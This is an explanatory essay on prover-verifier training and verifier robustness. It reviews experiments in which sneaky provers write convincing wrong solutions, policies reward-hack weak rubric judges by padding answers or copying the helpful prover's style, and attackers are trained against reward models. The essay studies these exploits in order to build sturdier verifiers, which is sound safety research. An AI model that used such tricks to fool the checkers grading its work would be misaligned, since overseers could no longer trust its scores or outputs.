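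More encouragingly, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that although fine-tuning an old attacker broke KataGo's early defences again, each gain in win rate took more compute than it had against an undefended program. With much more adversarial training, attacks might therefore require too much compute to be practical. That would guarantee something about how much compute an attacker needs, but not that the verifier is right.

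Go is very different from checking written mathematics, and we can't infer from these experiments how often a fresh sneaky prover would beat a verifier that had survived its last round. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be easy to defend. The program is superhuman, and the rules limit the attacker's moves each turn. A small verifier that reads free-form text has neither advantage.

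### When the prover, the problems or the use changes

Suppose researchers replace the prover with a much more capable model and keep the old verifier. Every known exploit still works, since the verifier's scores haven't changed. But the failed attacks came from the old prover, and the new one may easily write solutions the old one would almost never have produced. If the new prover comes from another model family, Kirchner and colleagues' definition of soundness doesn't cover it. Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers miss more of the errors made by stronger models suggests the problem is real. Anil and colleagues wanted their verifiers to remain robust against more capable provers, but they tested this by training the same network further instead of using a larger one.

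A change in the problems can matter as much. A verifier might accept 0.1% of an attacker's wrong solutions to most problems but 30% of its wrong solutions to problems that involve counting calendar days. If one in 200 test problems is a calendar problem, the attacker's overall success rate is about 0.25%, and the verifier has a 47% chance of rejecting all 300 solutions in a test. If 40% of users' problems then involve the calendar, the same attacker succeeds against the same verifier 12% of the time.

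Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar problem when it checked honest answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder collection of expert questions, it accepted 134 of 417 wrong first answers (32%), about twice the rate on GPQA Diamond. It accepted only 24 of 96 correct ones (25%), so the answers it accepted were no longer more likely to be correct than those it rejected. In a stronger pair, with GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, the verifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones but still accepted 110 of 298 wrong answers (37%).

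The results on both question sets come from experiments in *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), which suggests that the weaker verifier lacked the knowledge to check the harder questions. It also explains why a longer conversation doesn't bring the guarantees of an interactive proof. In theory, if a false claim survives each round of questioning with probability at most $q$, it survives $T$ rounds with probability at most $q^T$. At $q = 0.5$, 12 rounds would let through at most one in 4,096 false claims. But a verifier that doesn't know the relevant chemistry may miss the same error in every round, and it can accept the claim after the first round.

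These verifiers were general-purpose chat models, so the figures don't show how well a verifier from prover-verifier training would perform on new problems. Kirchner and colleagues trained and tested theirs only on grade-school math, and left transfer to other subjects for future work.

The risk also changes if the verifier picks the best of many solutions instead of judging one. Picking the highest score optimises against the verifier, even though nobody trains the prover. Suppose half of the solutions to a problem are correct, and these all score 2. Nearly all the wrong ones score below 0, but one in 1,000 of them contains an exploit and scores 5. The verifier is almost always right when it judges solutions one at a time. It picks an exploit 0.2% of the time when it chooses from four solutions, two of them wrong, and 39% of the time when it chooses from 1,000, 500 of them wrong.

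Kirchner and colleagues' balanced best-of-$n$ test covers part of this risk, and their verifiers did better on it in later rounds. But the wrong solutions in that test were accidental mistakes by the helpful prover, so the test doesn't show what the verifier would pick if some candidates came from a prover trying to fool it.

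## How does the scheme break down?

Most of the evidence on how prover-verifier training fails comes from runs that Kirchner and colleagues report alongside their main one. They reused the data mixture tuned for the SRC reward when they trained with CGC and with other verifier sizes, so a run may have gone badly only because its settings were wrong. Over-optimisation is better documented because it also happens in ordinary reinforcement learning, where several groups measured it closely in 2025 and 2026.

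### The verifier learns to recognise the author

A verifier can fit its labels by recognising the helpful prover's style, because that prover supplies most of the correct solutions. Suppose 95% of helpful solutions are correct, 95% of sneaky ones are wrong, and only the helpful prover numbers its steps. A verifier that accepts solutions with numbered steps and rejects the rest is then right 95% of the time without checking any mathematics. It would also accept the 126 solution to the librarian problem if a sneaky prover numbered the steps.

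Kirchner and colleagues trained a new version of their small role classifier, the discriminator, for every 400 steps of prover training. They scored it by its *ROC AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one.

Under SRC, the AUC fell from near 1 at the end of the first round to near 0.5 in the last, while under CGC it stayed high throughout.

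The game itself may cause the drop under SRC. If a verifier gives high scores to the helpful style, the next sneaky prover gets more reward by copying it, and style then stops predicting correctness. But an AUC of 0.5 doesn't completely rule out the shortcut, because late verifiers also train on solutions from the early rounds, when the roles were easy to separate, and a larger model might detect differences that a very small discriminator misses.

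Kirchner and colleagues advise designers of such games to check whether the game encourages the roles to separate early. Researchers could run the discriminator during training and build the next data mixture from solutions produced before its AUC rose.

Researchers could also balance the mixture within each role, so that the helpful and sneaky provers each contribute equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. A verifier that only recognised which prover wrote a solution would then be right half the time. Finding enough correct solutions from the sneaky prover is hard because they become rare late in a phase, so most would have to come from early checkpoints. Neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Kim and Lee report trying this.

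### Why did training with CGC stall?

In the CGC run, the sneaky prover caught up faster in round 3 than in round 1, even though the round 3 verifier had trained on exploits from more provers. The number of steps the prover needed to catch up began to rise only in round 5.

Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the sneaky prover's accuracy dropped quickly under CGC, while its scores rose more slowly than under SRC. The rewards probably explain this. Under CGC, a sneaky prover that switches from a correct solution to a wrong one avoids the fixed penalty of −2, so the quickest way to raise its reward is to give any wrong solution. Under SRC, an unconvincing solution earns −1 whether or not it fits the prover's role, so the prover has to learn to be convincing early.

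They hypothesize that the roles under CGC quickly settle into distinct styles, which the verifier then learns. The high AUC supports this. The improvement from round 5 onward is harder to explain, because the roles were still easy to tell apart then. Either the verifiers improved despite the shortcut, or the later rise was chance.

They also say that CGC may have needed better settings or more rounds, and they didn't test its solutions on people. The run is a good practical reason to prefer SRC, but it doesn't show that a reward that puts the role first, as the theorem requires, has to fail. Repeating the CGC run with a mixture balanced within each role would help test whether style was the cause. It probably was if the verifiers then became harder to fool from round to round.

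### Verifiers that are too small or too large

In the runs by Kirchner and colleagues, training broke down both when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute and when it had the same amount, but in different ways.

In one first-round problem with the tiny verifier, the prover had to find the age of Shawna's father, which is 45. Its solution opens with many sentences about introducing useful notation, gives 3 × 5 as 190, and ends with an answer of 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier this limited can't check solutions at all. If so, it would give high scores to any filler that happened to resemble a good solution.

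The large verifier didn't become more robust, and the prover trained with it solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow. One possible reason for the lack of robustness gains is that a sneaky prover can easily simulate the mistakes of a model like itself. If so, an equally large verifier from a different model family should become more robust, which would be simple to test.

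The poor legibility may have a more basic cause. Training only pushes the prover to write solutions its verifier can follow, and a verifier as capable as the prover can presumably follow solutions that a person in a hurry could not.

Kirchner and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained provers on the verifier's score alone, using a separately tuned data mixture. Verifiers about 0.3% to 1% of the prover's size gained the most from the rounds, while those at 0.1% or below, and those of equal size, gained less. This makes bad settings a somewhat less likely explanation for both failures, but still a possible one, since the team again tuned the mixture at only one size.

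The best verifier size probably depends on the models and the problems. Kim and Lee's verifier has about a fifth as many parameters as their prover, yet the prover still took longer to fool it in round 2 than in round 1. This ratio isn't directly comparable with the others, which are based on pretraining compute. Anyone using new models would have to try several verifier sizes and retune the mixture for each.

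### The helpful prover gets worse late in a round

The helpful prover's accuracy declined late in training, and shared weights are the suspected cause. Kim and Lee saw the same decline in their reproduction. They trained their models through a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, which may have left the two roles little room to develop separately.

The reward could also be responsible, because SRC can reward a convincing wrong solution more than an unconvincing correct one. As the helpful prover gets better at raising its score, it could drift towards convincing wrong solutions even without a sneaky prover training alongside it. The reproduction doesn't settle this, because it used much the same reward.

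Training a prover in the helpful role only, against the same frozen verifier, could separate the two explanations. If the prover's accuracy still fell late in the phase, shared weights couldn't be the whole cause. Kirchner and colleagues trained provers in the sneaky role alone to test their verifiers, but they don't report doing the same for the helpful role.

Kim and Lee's separate solver avoids the problem, since the faithful translator keeps the solver's answer even though it shares weights with the sneaky translator. So sharing weights doesn't always cause visible harm, at least when the faithful translator's task is as easy as copying an answer from the prompt.

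Giving each role its own adapter would stop the interference in a system without a translator. It would take more training, and it might make the first failure worse, since separate sets of weights could more easily drift into different styles.

An easier remedy is to use a checkpoint of the helpful prover from before the decline. Researchers can identify one because they have the correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues took the solutions for their main human study from the last checkpoint of each round, after any decline. An earlier checkpoint might have shown a smaller legibility tax, but it would have had less training in writing convincing solutions, so people might have found its solutions harder to judge.

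### Over-optimising a frozen score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the standard account of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against those imperfect copies. The scores from the copies kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose and then fell.

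Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score, measured from its starting value, with

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the peak comes at $d \approx 10.3$, a KL divergence of about 106. Beyond a KL divergence of about 790, the model is worse than when it started.

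A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score a model could reach at a given distance from its start. Larger models gained less from optimisation, but peaked at a similar distance and over-optimised by a similar amount. Making the prover better at the task would therefore not by itself prevent over-optimisation.

Adding exploits to the verifier's training data should push the peak further out, but researchers have no formula for how many they need. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding a scaling law for it.

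The closest equivalent in the prover-verifier setting is the series of runs in which Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover with the verifier's score alone. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, though with verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size it sometimes collapsed sooner than in an earlier round. The prover also reached a higher accuracy before collapsing when the verifier was larger.

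The flawed pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people judged these solutions. This is weak evidence against a benefit, partly because the study used a verifier of the size that sometimes got worse. Still, robustness to over-optimisation is not the same as legibility to people, and there is evidence of both only for the two-role game.

Wolf and colleagues' experiment on repeated rounds of human feedback also suggests that retraining postpones the collapse. In their first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar KL values with every method they compared for combining the training data.

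### How much do policies exploit a weak verifier?

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how exploitation grows during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted checklist of what a good answer should contain, and a language model, acting as the verifier, decided which items the answer satisfied.

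One experiment compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models that played no part in training judged the results. At regular checkpoints, the researchers took the items the verifier had newly credited since the last checkpoint and computed the weighted share that all three judges rejected.

| Verifier used in training | Subject | New credits that all three judges rejected |
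|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Accuracy on ordinary answers would have understated the difference between these verifiers. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited two to four times as many items as GPT-OSS-120B. During training, it wrongly credited about seven times as many. Optimisation therefore made the weaker verifier's errors much more common.

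About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only one of an item's two requirements. The 126 solution has much the same flaw, since it calculates today's books but omits yesterday's. The mix of errors barely changed during training, whereas the sneaky prover's exploits in the Kirchner experiments generally became subtler. One likely reason is that nobody retrained the verifier here, so the model could keep using the same exploits.

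The exploitation also made the answers worse. Performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 with the weak verifier and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger verifier, performance was still improving at the last checkpoint.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that requires no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probabilities the same model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two narrows as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the judges' scores were highest. The weak verifier's score could not be used to decide when to stop, because it rose until the end of the run or close to it. In school mathematics, researchers can already use the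 known answers to tell when a helpful prover is getting worse, so a signal like this would matter most on problems without an answer key.

A better verifier doesn't fix a bad grading standard, though. Even with the stronger verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete than the original's but less concise and less accurate. Prover-verifier training has a similar weakness, because it labels a solution correct whenever the final answer is right, even if the reasoning is faulty.

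### Which errors can a policy exploit?

Gupta and Joshi conclude that a model can exploit a systematic false acceptance only if it can produce whatever triggers it. Random errors are often less dangerous. In one study that they review, training on unit tests degraded only gradually when up to 15% of verdicts were flipped at random for whole groups of solutions. In another, the model found an error in a judge of mathematics answers, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. Most of the wrongly accepted answers were empty.

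The survey also covers a fine-tuned verifier that wrote out its judgements and one that only gave scores. A model learned to exploit the first, while the second withstood the same kind of training. But score-only verifiers aren't safe in general, because this scheme uses them too and provers exploited them repeatedly in the Kirchner experiments. A model also exploited one verifier that had withstood attacks using the verifier's gradients, so resistance to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee resistance to others.

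*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) isolates the effect of a verifier's errors by using a task with an exact checker. A 4-billion-parameter model has to cite the reasons behind a decision made under written rules, and a program can compute whether each reason mattered. The experiment trained the model against deliberately weakened checkers and also scored every response with the exact one.

One weakened checker tested only whether the cited reasons were sufficient, and the model learned to pad its list with irrelevant ones. In every replication, the model earned less true reward than one trained on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most. A second overgenerous checker, built differently, did even more damage. The padding also carried over to a set of real policies, but it didn't show up in an overall accuracy score.

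### Repairing the verifier

The simplest repair is to add a check for the exploit. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led a language-model judge to accept wrong results. A general check on style prevented further exploitation in the follow-up experiments. But people can write such a check only after they notice the exploit.

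Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automate the search, with a procedure much like the prover-verifier rounds. They train a language model to attack a frozen reward model, add the successful attacks to the training data, and train a new reward model from scratch. Their method doesn't need known answers. A second reward model takes their place, and the attacker earns

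$$R_{\text{adv}} = R_1 - \lambda R_2 \quad \text{if } R_1 > T,$$

where $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the second model's score, and $T$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt. If $R_1$ is below the threshold, the attacker earns less than it would for any response above it. The best attack is therefore a response that the target rates highly and the second model rates very low.

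They tested this with a gold reward model and counted an attack as successful if the target ranked it above another response but the gold model ranked it below. On 128 test prompts, the trained attacker succeeded every time, while a policy trained for too long on the target's score succeeded 7.6% of the time. This supports having a dedicated sneaky role, because ordinary over-optimisation exposed far fewer of the target's errors. The attacker did have an advantage, since they generated four attacks for each prompt and kept the one with the largest disagreement between the two models. Similar attacks on three leading reward models, one with 340 billion parameters, succeeded more than 80% of the time.

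Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 attacks per round. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked, though a different attacker might still succeed. Policies could train on the repaired reward model for three times as many steps without visible over-optimisation.

The second reward model is also a weaker guide than an answer key. If both models overrate the same bad response, the attacker gets little reward for finding it. Disagreement between the models correlated strongly with the quality of the attacker's responses (−0.70), but hardly at all with the quality of ordinary responses (−0.05). Disagreement can therefore flag extreme cases but can't grade typical solutions, so prover-verifier training should keep its answer key wherever one exists.

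In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) turn the search into a Stackelberg game between a leader and a follower. The evaluator is a frozen group of five preference models rather than a player, and each model predicts which of two responses people would prefer. The leader writes a response, and the follower reads it and writes an alternative that makes the five models disagree as much as possible. The leader learns to write responses that make this difficult. The researchers hope that comparisons with high disagreement will contain errors worth sending to human judges.

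Comparisons were flagged if their disagreement was high enough to rank in the top 10% for the untrained models. Another language model was then used to identify which flagged comparisons the evaluator had got wrong. These errors made up 9.6% of all comparisons from the trained pair, against 4.4% of all comparisons from the untrained pair.

This gain depends on whether human labels are scarce. Training more than tripled the number of flagged comparisons, so a smaller share of them were errors (29.7%, compared with roughly 44% for the untrained pair). Someone who pays for each label would therefore find more errors per label by checking the comparisons the untrained pair flagged. The untrained pair also made more errors overall (34.3% against 19.4%), although some were near-ties in which the wrong preference matters little.

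Formenti and colleagues found the errors but did not retrain the preference models on corrected labels, so their experiments do not show whether the corrections would make the evaluator harder to exploit.
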